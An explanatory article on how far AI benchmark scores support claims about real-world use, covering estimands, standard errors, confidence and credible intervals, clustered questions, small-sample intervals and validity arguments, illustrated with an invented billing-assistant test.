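# What benchmark results can say about real-world use, and with what confidence

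## What is being claimed when a benchmark score is applied to real use?

An AI benchmark is a standard test made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Developers publish their systems' scores at release, and researchers use scores to judge whether a new method beats an old one. Buyers and officials also use them to judge how a system would perform in an office, a clinic or a call centre. This last use needs more than the score, because the test did not include the people and problems found in a real workplace.

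Benchmarks began as a way to compare research groups. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the modern form to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, needed to know whether the work it funded was making progress. The agency set concrete problems, released data for building systems, and scored every system on data its builders had not seen. Researchers across the sciences have since based much broader claims on such scores, including some that the tests were not designed to support.

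Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) investigates why benchmarking has worked despite its flaws. In an essay of the same title, Hardt remarks that technology executives now tell shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers the tests fundamentally broken but fixable.

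### The parts of a benchmark

In an invented example, a firm wants an AI assistant to answer its customers' billing questions, and first tests it on a benchmark of 400 billing questions. The assistant answers 340 correctly, or 85%. Of the 400 questions, 300 are routine, such as "When is my payment due?", and the assistant answers 279 of those correctly, or 93%. The other 100 are disputes, in which a customer contests a charge, and the assistant answers 61% of those correctly.

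The 400 questions are the benchmark's items, each with an input and a criterion for success. A single attempt at an item is a trial. One trial does not settle whether a system can handle an item, because a language model's output varies from run to run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a system that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. The billing firm ran one trial per question, so some of its 340 passes and some of its 60 failures were due to chance.

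The system under test is usually more than a language model. Software around the model (a "harness" or "scaffold") feeds it inputs, lets it use tools and returns the results, and Anthropic points out that a test of an agent tests the model and harness together. The 85% therefore belongs to one version of the model with one set of instructions and tools. If the firm later cuts off the assistant's access to account records, it has a different system that nobody has tested.

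The test set-up also affects how well a score applies to real use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses the word "protocol" for the full set of procedures: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model, and how to score its responses. These choices can make the test easier than real use. For example, an assistant that receives one clear question has an easier job than one whose customer takes six messages to explain what they need.

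A grader decides whether each answer counts as correct. The grader may be a person, code that compares the answer with a reference, or a second language model. Code is fast and consistent but can fail a good answer that has an unexpected form. A model handles free text better, but its grades vary and someone has to check them against human judgement. So the 85% is, strictly, the share of answers that this grader passed.

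Finally, the average doesn't show the mix of questions in the test. The billing score is 85% because whoever assembled the test included three routine questions for every dispute, and no kind of question in it has an 85% success rate.

### Four claims from one number

The firm's manager could cite the 85% in support of any of these statements:

- The assistant gets about 85% of these 400 questions right.
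- It gets about 85% of billing questions like these right.
- It will get about 85% of our own customers' billing questions right.
- Customers who take a billing problem to it will generally end up with the problem solved.

In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that someone sets out to estimate. Each statement uses the same 85% to estimate a different estimand.

For the 400 questions themselves, the estimand is benchmark accuracy, the system's expected score on the fixed items of one benchmark. This is the average the firm would approach if it ran the same questions repeatedly. It may not be exactly 85%, because chance affects single trials. Sometimes benchmark accuracy is all a team needs to know, for example when it has just updated its assistant and wants to check that it still passes the items it used to pass.

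A claim about "questions like these" concerns generalized accuracy, the expected score on the wider population of items from which one assumes the benchmark comes. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes this from benchmark accuracy and warns that evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without making clear which they mean. In NIST's data, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the population as a fixed but unknown distribution, and for many benchmarks it is hard to say what that distribution is. If the firm's staff wrote the 400 questions themselves, the population is perhaps all the questions they would write if they continued, which is quite different from the questions customers ask.

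The manager's statement about the firm's own customers is a claim about deployment accuracy, which is the expected score on the cases the system meets in the setting of use, judged by the standard that applies there. The setting of use includes the users, their inputs, the tools, the procedures and the period. Suppose most of the firm's customers look up due dates on the website and write in only to contest a charge. Disputes would then make up far more than a quarter of the questions, and deployment accuracy could fall well below 85% even though the assistant hadn't changed. The standard may differ too, since a billing supervisor might reject an answer that the test's grader accepted. For a customer-facing application, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to make the prompt format, interaction style and task complexity as close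 to real usage as is practical, which narrows the difference between test and use.

A good outcome for the customer is a separate matter. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends a conversation by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Likewise, a billing assistant can explain a refund perfectly while the refund never arrives. Conversely, on a flight-booking problem in the benchmark τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution was better for the user.

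This claim has no predefined quantity to estimate. Someone must first choose an outcome, such as money returned or no second call within a month, and then a comparison, since some customers would have solved the problem without the assistant. Methods for measuring such outcomes are less settled than those for scoring answers. In August 2026, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world impact and outcomes of AI systems.

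Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, specify an estimand using a scheme borrowed from the international guidelines for clinical trials. An evaluator has to fix four things: the metric, the population, the way of acquiring the data (with rules for missing or inconsistent data), and the way of summarising the results. For the billing assistant's deployment accuracy, the metric might be whether a supervisor would accept the answer, and the population might be every billing question that arrives by chat between January and March. Problems with the data rules tend to go unnoticed. For example, some customers will give up halfway through. If the firm drops them instead of counting them as failures, it is estimating a different quantity, and probably a more flattering one. The summary could be a plain average or one that gives more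 weight to larger sums of money. Binette and Reiter complain that evaluators too often stop once they have computed a score, without directly considering how performance might carry over beyond the benchmark.

### Standard errors, confidence intervals and credible intervals

Careful evaluators publish a score with a margin of error, which is based on the idea of repeated sampling and has a narrower meaning than most readers assume.

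A greengrocer receives several thousand apples and wants to know what share of them are bruised. The greengrocer checks 100 at random and finds 12 bruised. Another 100 from the same load might have included 9, or 15. The standard error is the typical size of this random error in an estimate, here about 3 percentage points. The greengrocer can use it to calculate a confidence interval, a range around the estimate, which here runs from about 6% to about 18%.

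Now suppose the greengrocer puts the apples back, mixes the load, draws another 100, works out a new range, and repeats this many times. The ranges will vary, although the true share of bruised apples stays the same. If the method is sound, about 95 in every 100 ranges will contain the true share. The stated 95% is the confidence level.

Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the range contains the quantity of interest. With random draws from the whole load, coverage is close to the confidence level. But if a greengrocer took apples only from the top of each crate, where fewer get crushed, the ranges would tend to be too low and might miss the true share most of the time, even though the greengrocer calculated them the same way and still labelled them 95%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes this condition in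 its definition. The 95% holds for intervals calculated "in valid applications", and validity depends on many assumptions, often unstated, about how researchers collected the data, analysed them and chose which results to present.

The 95% also describes how the method performs over many uses, not the probability that the share of bruised apples in this particular load lies between 6% and 18%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this difference with a deliberately silly procedure, which uses two independent measurements of a continuous quantity. If the first measurement is larger, the interval includes every number; otherwise, it is empty. Before anyone measures, the procedure has a 50% chance of producing an interval that contains the true value, so it is a 50% confidence procedure. Afterwards, anyone can see whether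 the interval contains the value, so "50%" no longer describes what they know. Ordinary intervals behave much better, but the definition of a confidence interval does not guarantee this.

A credible interval does give the probability that people want, that the quantity lies within the stated range. This probability depends on a model of how the data arise and on a prior, which expresses what one believed beforehand as probabilities. A greengrocer who has bought from the same orchard for years, and has rarely seen more than 8% of a load bruised, would combine that record with the 12 bruised apples in 100 and would probably get a lower range. But a greengrocer with a different history could get a different range from the same 100 apples.

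People confuse confidence intervals with credible intervals partly because "confidence" means a degree of belief in everyday speech. Morey and colleagues suggest that "coverage procedure" would have been a more accurate name. The two intervals also often agree numerically. *An Early Stage Researcher's Primer on Systems Medicine Terminology* notes that with certain priors they are identical and only the interpretation differs. For 340 correct answers out of 400, a prior that treats every accuracy as equally likely gives a credible interval whose ends lie within half a percentage point of those of the usual confidence interval, so someone who mixes them up in a case like this will seldom notice any harm.

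Training does not seem to help people much in interpreting confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. The 2% may slightly understate their understanding, since one of the statements expressed 95% confidence that the interval held the true mean, which is a common textbook wording, and other researchers have criticised the questionnaire. But in other surveys, of medical residents and nursing faculty in the United States, only 12% to 46% answered questions about confidence intervals correctly.

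### Validity belongs to the claim

A benchmark's validity depends on how its scores are interpreted and used, though people often treat it as a fixed property of the test. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes a definition from the joint standards of the main US professional bodies in educational testing: validity is "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for proposed uses. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to machine learning with the formula M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M and a set of assumptions A together imply the inference I. The claim about the 400 billing questions needs few assumptions, but a claim about the firm's customers needs many more, and those extra assumptions need evidence beyond the score.

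A rival account treats validity as a property of the test itself rather than of how its scores are interpreted. On this account, a test is valid if the trait it is supposed to measure exists and causes the scores. Truong and Koyejo adopt a condition of this kind in *AI Measurement Science*, a 2026 Stanford textbook, but add that data alone cannot establish validity and that it takes an accumulation of evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary. For someone deciding whether to rely on a score, the account that ties validity to a claim is more practical, because it shows what has to be checked again when the claim changes. If a second firm bought the same assistant, ran the same 400 questions and got the same 85%, it would still need evidence about its own customers.

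## What does a 95% confidence interval on a benchmark score cover?

The billing assistant answered 340 of 400 questions correctly, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 81.5% to 88.5%. This interval is for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark. It is wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy, and it gives no basis for 95% confidence about deployment accuracy.

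Many benchmark papers report no confidence interval at all. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

### The idealised sampling model

The calculation depends on the idealised sampling model, in which the test items are independent random draws from one population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied it to language models by asking evaluators to imagine that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The score is then an estimate of an underlying skill. Real benchmark questions are rarely drawn at random. For example, the billing firm's staff wrote the 400 questions in its benchmark.

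Let p be the assistant's generalized accuracy. Draw one question from the population and let the assistant answer it once. The score is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. Its variance (the average squared distance from that average) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). With n independent draws the variances add up, and dividing the total score by n to get an average divides the variance by n². That leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is its square root:

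SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Nobody knows p, so evaluators use the observed score instead. For the billing test, √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) is 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The central limit theorem lets us turn the standard error into an interval. The average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, even when each score can only be 0 or 1. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here 3.5 points, on each side of 85%. Statisticians call this the Wald interval, or the normal approximation.

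Because n is under a square root, precision is expensive. To halve the standard error to 0.9 points, the firm would need 1,600 questions.

The formula also applies only to scores of 0 or 1. If the grader gives partial credit, the evaluator has to calculate the variance from the scores themselves. Miller notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula even for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

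### Which questions, and which answers

Chance affected the 85% score in two ways. Another set of 400 questions might have been easier or harder, and the assistant might have answered the same 400 differently on another day. Miller separates the two. If x is the assistant's probability of success on a particular question, then Var(x), the variance of x across questions, measures the variation due to which questions were chosen. On any one question, the score from a single trial has variance x(1 − x), which is zero if the assistant always passes or always fails and largest if it passes half the time. The average of x(1 − x) over all questions measures the variation due to the assistant's inconsistency. The two parts add up to the total variance of the score from one trial on a randomly chosen question.

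Two hypothetical assistants both score 85% on a 400-question test. One has an 85% chance of success on every question. The other always succeeds on 85% of the questions and always fails on the rest. The total variance is 0.1275 for both, so a single run gives them the same interval and cannot distinguish them. On a second run, the first assistant's score would probably change a little, while the second's would stay exactly the same. A single run therefore measures the second assistant's benchmark accuracy without error. The estimate of its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of 1.8 points, because a different 400 questions would contain a different share of the ones it cannot do.

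Now suppose the evaluator collects K answers to each of the n questions and averages them. The inconsistency shrinks by a factor of K, while the luck in the choice of questions stays where it was:

Generalized accuracy: SE = √( (Var(x) + average of x(1 − x) / K) / n )

Benchmark accuracy: SE = √( (average of x(1 − x) / K) / n )

Miller works through a case in which the probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that there are as many questions with a 10% chance of success as with a 50% or a 90% chance. The average score is then 50%, Var(x) is 1/12, and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/6. For a test of 400 questions, the standard errors in percentage points are:

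| Answers per question (K) | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 1.4 | 0 |

As the assistant answers the same 400 questions more times, the standard error for benchmark accuracy tends to zero, because the only source of error is variation in its answers between runs. The standard error for accuracy on the wider population of questions can't fall below 1.4 points, however, because repetition doesn't add to the sample of 400 questions.

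If an evaluator can run 4,000 trials, collecting ten answers to each of 400 questions gives a standard error of 1.6 points for generalized accuracy, while collecting one answer to each of 4,000 different questions gives 0.8. New questions are therefore the better choice if someone can write them at a reasonable price. An evaluator who collects ten answers to each of 400 questions can easily put n = 4,000 into the basic formula by mistake. The reported standard error will then be 0.8 points instead of 1.6, and the published interval will be half as wide as it should be.

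Miller advises against removing the inconsistency by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Take a true/false test in which the success probabilities are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability above one half becomes 1 and every one below it becomes 0. This removes the inconsistency but triples Var(x), from 1/12 to 1/4. With 400 questions the standard error for generalized accuracy is back at 2.5 points, and repetition can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average itself. If the probabilities run from one third to 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%, so the evaluator is measuring a different system. When a model answers in a single word, Miller suggests using the probability it assigns to the correct word, which removes the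 inconsistency without altering the model.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined question-by-question results from many models and found that a model nearly always passes many questions and nearly always fails others, rather than having evenly spread success rates. The Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's average score, fits these success rates well. Under this distribution, the luck of the questions and the model's inconsistency contribute equally to the variance.

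If the billing assistant follows this pattern, its single run has a standard error of 1.3 points for benchmark accuracy and 1.8 for generalized accuracy. The manager could quote 82.5% to 87.5% if the claim is only about these 400 questions. Ten answers per question would reduce the two standard errors to 0.4 and 1.3. These figures depend on the curve, though, and a firm can't check it with only one answer per question. It needs at least two answers to each question to estimate the split.

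When a test is run several times, the variation between runs is better estimated by measuring the inconsistency on each question and then averaging than by comparing the total scores. Wang shows that using only the totals discards most of the information. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate.

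The spread between runs also supports only a claim about benchmark accuracy. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on this spread alone. That is the right choice when the goal is to know a fixed list of questions, as in a driving theory test with a published list. But most people who quote a Terminal-Bench score mean to make a claim about command-line work in general.

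### NIST's statistical model

The NIST report that separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also compares ways of estimating both. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) ran simulations and tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages).

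One approach needs only averages. The evaluator scores each question, takes the mean, and calculates a standard error for whichever of the two accuracies they want to estimate. The other approach uses a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the general technique. For pass/fail questions, it works roughly as follows.

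First, the evaluator treats each trial as a weighted coin toss with its own probability of success. Adding 20 points to an 85% probability would push it past 100%, so the evaluator then converts the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 85% chance becomes 1.73 and an even chance becomes 0.

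On this scale, the evaluator writes each trial's value as a sum of effects. In the simplest version, these are the system's ability and the question's difficulty. Suppose the billing assistant's ability is 1.73. A question 1.5 harder than average leaves 0.23, which converts to a 56% chance of success. A question 1.5 easier than average gives 3.23, or 96%.

The model is called "mixed" because it treats the difficulties of the 400 questions as random draws from a single bell curve, whose width the evaluator estimates. This adds a shape for the population of questions to the idealised sampling model. Because the difficulties share a curve, the estimate for each question also uses information from the others. If the assistant fails a question that every other system passes, the fitted model attributes less of the failure to the question's difficulty than it would if every system had failed.

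Finally, the evaluator has to convert the result back into a percentage by averaging the chance of success over the whole distribution of difficulties. Using only the chance of success on a question of average difficulty gives the wrong answer. In the example, that chance is 85%, but the correct figure, the average of 96% and 56%, is 76%.

NIST's summary compares the resulting intervals on GPQA-Diamond. For benchmark accuracy, the simple calculation (the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n) gives much wider intervals than a method designed for fixed questions, because it includes uncertainty from sampling questions even though benchmark accuracy concerns only the questions in the benchmark. For generalized accuracy, the simple calculation is valid but gives the widest intervals. Running more trials per question narrows them, and the GLMM narrows them further. The point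 estimates of generalized accuracy are similar under all three methods, so the choice of method mostly affects how much uncertainty the evaluator reports.

The GLMM also splits the variance as Miller does, into differences between questions and inconsistency across repeated trials of the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their results varied more between questions. The argument task showed the opposite pattern. Someone who could pay for more trials would therefore gain more from repeating questions on the argument task and from adding new questions on the table task.

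The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) gives a full model of this family, in which every random effect follows a bell curve centred on zero and is independent of the others. The bell curve is doubtful for the billing test, because routine questions and disputes probably form two clumps of difficulty. The evaluator could add a term for the type of question, or at least plot the estimated difficulties to check their shape. NIST counts this kind of checking among the method's advantages. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' labels, which suggests either that different things are hard for people and for language models or that the labels are unreliable.

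Keller and colleagues claim good results for GLMMs whose assumed structure is close to the truth. According to Arawjo, they also restrict their analysis to pass/fail data and warn that very small benchmarks limit what any method of this kind can do.

### Questions that belong together

The idealised sampling model assumes that questions are drawn independently, but many benchmarks group their questions. A reading test may ask twelve questions about one passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it will probably get several of them wrong, so the twelve questions provide less information than twelve questions about different passages would.

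Clustered standard errors, which Miller takes from the social sciences, allow for this. The squared clustered standard error is the ordinary squared standard error plus a term for pairs of questions from the same group. To get that term, each question's distance from the average score is multiplied by the other's, and the products for all pairs, counted in both orders, are summed and divided by n². With an average of 85%, the product is about +0.72 for two failures (0.85 × 0.85), +0.02 for two passes, and −0.13 for a pass and a failure. If the questions in a group are unrelated, these products cancel out over many pairs and the standard error hardly changes. If failures tend to occur in the same groups, the positive products add up and the standard error grows.

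Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which puts 250 mathematics problems into ten languages each, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. A benchmark's structure shows that a correction is needed, but its size depends on how the system behaves.

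Suppose the billing firm's staff invented 100 customer accounts and wrote four questions about each. If the assistant always passed or failed all four together, the firm would have only 100 independent observations. The standard error would be 3.6 points, and the interval would run from 78% to 92%. With a milder correlation of 0.3 between results on questions about the same account, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the interval would run from 80% to 90%. The published interval of 81.5% to 88.5% is right only if those results are uncorrelated.

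Corrections can be much larger in experiments that repeat variations of a few set-ups. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), language models play strategic games, and groups of trials share a prompt, a history and a game. The paper estimates uncertainty with a cluster bootstrap, which builds thousands of artificial datasets by drawing whole groups at random, some more than once. The spread of results across these datasets gives the confidence interval. For the four individual models, these intervals were typically about four times as wide as intervals that treated the trials as independent, and for all the models pooled together they were 7.6 times as wide.

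The correction needs a reasonable number of groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports simulations in which each person had written several texts. Accurate intervals required both replacing the number of texts with the smaller effective number and adjusting the degrees of freedom. In practice, that adjustment means using a multiplier larger than 1.96 when there are few people.

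### Small tests

The central limit theorem applies to large samples, but it doesn't specify how large is large enough. In *Position*, which argues against using the normal approximation for small tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how far coverage falls short. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, even though the simulated questions were independent. Coverage was worse with fewer questions.

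The problem arises because the formula uses the observed score in place of the true one. Suppose that 20 of the firm's 400 questions are about direct debits and the assistant answers all 20 correctly. The observed score is 100%, so 1 − p is zero, which makes the standard error zero and the Wald interval 100% to 100%. That interval implies that the assistant never makes a mistake about direct debits, which 20 correct answers can't establish.

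An assistant with a true accuracy of 95% will get every question right on a 20-question test 36% of the time, and the nominal 95% interval then has no width and excludes the true accuracy. Across all possible scores, the interval contains the true accuracy about 64% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in published data. On a 20-question test of tool use, some models' intervals had no width and others extended above 100%.

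The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids this by a small change in the reasoning. It contains every value of the true accuracy for which the observed score would be unsurprising, and it calculates the standard error from that hypothetical accuracy, not from the observed score. If the true accuracy were 84%, the standard error for 20 questions would be 8.2 points. A score of 100% would then lie 16 points above the truth, which is just about 1.96 standard errors. So 84% is the lowest accuracy that still fits the result, and the interval runs from 84% to 100%. In general, with z = 1.96 and s for the observed score, the ends are:

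( s + z²/2n ± z √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Anglin explains the centre of the Wilson interval as the score the system would have if it had answered about four more questions and got half of them right. Those extra questions matter a lot when there are 20 real ones and hardly at all when there are 400. For 340 correct answers out of 400, the Wilson interval is 81.2% to 88.2%, which is the Wald interval moved down by a third of a percentage point.

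Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a credible interval based on the Beta distribution. With a prior that treats every accuracy as equally likely, the probabilities after the test follow a Beta distribution whose parameters are the number of passes plus one and the number of failures plus one. The interval contains the middle 95% of this distribution. For 20 passes out of 20, the distribution is Beta(21, 1), and the interval runs from 84% to 99.9%. The older Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage for any true accuracy when the draws are independent. This guarantee makes the interval wider, from 83% to 100% in this example.

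The bootstrap, which resamples the data, does not help. If all 20 scores are passes, every resampled dataset also consists of 20 passes, and the interval again has no width. In Anglin's simulations with 10 to 250 texts, the basic bootstrap and the Wald interval were the least accurate methods, and Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) deals with agents that operate a computer, which evaluators may run only a few times. It recommends the Wilson interval and reports coverage close to the stated level with as few as three runs.

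Miller defends the normal approximation on the grounds that it applies widely. It works for any score with finite variance, including partial credit, provided that there are many questions, and Miller sees no need for bootstrapping unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. The same approach works for clustered questions, paired comparisons of two systems, and calculating how large a test should be. It also gives a single number that fits in brackets under the score. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation about detecting a three-point difference between two systems. If developers followed that advice, the problem with small samples would seldom arise.

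Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation is fine when its conditions hold, as on benchmarks with thousands of questions. They doubt that important benchmarks will be that large, because questions that only an expert can write or mark are expensive. CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts with expert labels, cost an estimated $2 million. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75 tasks. Large benchmarks also tend to consist of small parts, and people want to know the score on each part. The alternatives to the approximation take a line or two of code and do no worse on large tests, so Bowyer and colleagues think nobody should have to decide whether a sample is large enough.

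The simulation by Bowyer and colleagues is weaker evidence for the Beta interval than it looks, because it drew the true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1. The Beta interval starts from that same prior, and a credible interval has the right average coverage by construction when the true values are drawn from its prior. But the Wilson interval has no such advantage and also did well. When Bowyer and colleagues reran the simulations with mostly strong or mostly weak systems, the coverage of the Bayesian intervals generally stayed at or above that of the normal approximation.

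For a single pass/fail score on independent questions, there is little reason to prefer the Wald interval. The choice of interval matters most on small tests. For the 20 questions about direct debits, it determines whether the interval is usable, but for all 400 questions it moves the ends by only a third of a point. Having four questions per customer account could double the width, so a firm with a 400-question test should account for this grouping first.

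The Wilson interval doesn't correct for grouped questions because, like the Wald interval, it assumes the questions are independent. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests with grouped questions, even intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true score less often than stated. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the groups achieved the stated coverage at every sample size.

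### The population behind the interval

Each of these methods accounts only for the sources of chance that the evaluator includes in the calculation, normally the draw of the questions and the variation in the answers. Everything else is treated as fixed, including the instructions, the harness and the grader. Hardy and colleagues studied how this affects rankings on 22 agent benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the rankings was at least 0.93 for complete systems, each a model in a particular harness. For the underlying models, with the harness treated as one of many that an evaluator might have used, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the figures for the models by at most about 0.10, because the uncertainty came from testing only two or three harnesses.

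The interval also treats the population of questions as fixed. Suppose the billing firm's staff write another 3,600 questions in the same style and the assistant still scores 85%. The standard error falls to 0.6 points and the interval narrows to between 83.9% and 86.1%. The firm now has a precise estimate of how the assistant does on the kind of question its staff write. But customers may ask about other things, leave out the account number, or be angry, and the formula doesn't account for any of that, however large n is. Hardy and colleagues give the same warning about their own model, that showing a result generalizes to new tasks like those in the benchmark does not establish that the benchmark represents real-world use.

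## What else must be true for the score to describe real use?

To claim anything about customers, the billing firm's manager needs reasons to think the test resembles the real work in the ways that matter. Educational testers have a similar problem, because universities use a few hours of exam answers to predict years of study. Their standard approach owes much to the measurement specialist Michael Kane, and Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt his 2013 account to benchmarks.

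### From a score to a claim

Kane treats a claim based on a score as the conclusion of an argument, so the claim needs premises to support it. Freiesleben and Zezulka turn this idea into a four-step procedure.

The evaluator first states exactly what they intend to conclude from the score. For example, the manager could write that, from January to March, supervisors would accept at least 80% of the assistant's answers to billing questions that arrive by chat. "The assistant is good at billing" is too vague to check.

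Next, the evaluator lists what must be true for the inference to be sound. Customers' questions must be similar enough to the test questions, the live assistant must have the same tools as the tested one, supervisors must agree with the test's grader, and nothing important can change before the end of March.

The firm then looks for evidence for and against each condition. It might count the disputes in 200 old chats, or ask a supervisor to re-mark 50 of the test answers. Scores for subgroups are evidence too, and the firm already has a worrying one, since the assistant gets only 61% of disputes right.

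Finally, the evaluator narrows the claim to fit the evidence and checks the narrower claim in the same way. If most of the old chats turn out to be disputes, the manager might limit the claim to routine questions. That claim holds only if someone separates routine questions from disputes before the assistant answers them.

Kane compares the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge. One failed span can make the bridge useless even if the others are sound, so Freiesleben and Zezulka advise evaluators to concentrate on the weakest. The billing firm has a good estimate of the sampling error on its 400 questions but knows almost nothing about how those questions compare with its customers'. Another thousand staff-written questions would reduce the sampling error but would not show whether the test resembles what customers ask.

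### Four inferences and their conditions

Many arguments from benchmarks share the same steps, so Freiesleben and Zezulka give general conditions for each step that evaluators can reuse. These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones are sometimes enough.

A generalization inference goes from the score on the test items to generalized accuracy. It requires the idealised sampling model, a large enough sample, and items that are independent of the system under test. A developer violates independence by training the model on the test questions. The billing firm would violate it by reading the assistant's 60 failures, rewriting its instructions to fix them, and reporting the new score on the same 400 questions. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, some dependence of this sort is tolerable, but the justifiable margin of error may become much wider.

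An extrapolation inference extends a conclusion from one benchmark to other relevant ones. It requires performance to hold up across related tasks and sources of data, and the score on one metric to be informative about the scores on others. For the billing firm, the other benchmark could be a marked set of last month's customer chats. The evidence for this inference is mostly empirical. Similar-looking data don't guarantee similar scores, since image-recognition systems scored lower when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet benchmark using the original method. The condition about metrics is easy to overlook. The firm's test counts wrong answers, but its finance director may care about how much money those errors lose, and 60 errors about due dates cost much less than 60 errors about refunds.

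A conceptualization inference goes from benchmarks to a task that people describe in words, such as "handling billing enquiries". For the inference to hold, the test has to capture the essential parts of the task, its items have to represent the different kinds of case, and its metric has to reflect what success means. The evidence for this is mostly conceptual and has to come from someone who knows the job. An experienced clerk might point out that many people who ask when a payment is due want to know whether they can pay late. A test with one reference answer per question would miss that part of the job.

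A decision inference goes from performance to a rule for action. Suppose the firm decides that the assistant may answer without a human check wherever its accuracy is above 90%. The rule has to reflect the costs and benefits of the firm's options, treat different groups of customers fairly, and cause no more wider harm than other rules would. With 93% accuracy on routine questions, the assistant could answer them unchecked. But the rule treats all errors alike, the 7% of answers that are wrong might go mainly to customers who write in a second language, and clerks who no longer see routine questions may become slower at recognising unusual ones. The firm can therefore accept a sound interpretation of the score and still reject the rule.

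Freiesleben and Zezulka also describe a predictability inference, in which we infer from the poor scores of many different models that there is a limit on how well anyone could predict something. This inference matters for forecasts of people's lives but hardly for billing.

### What a capability means

Conceptualization is harder when the claim is about a general capability. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that Kane's approach focuses on what people infer from a score and leaves open what the score is supposed to measure. This is a serious problem for a word like "reasoning". When we call a colleague a sharp reasoner, we expect them to handle mathematics and complicated legal cases, and probably to have a good memory. People expect the same of a language model that has done well on a "reasoning benchmark",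 whether or not anyone has checked that it meets those expectations.

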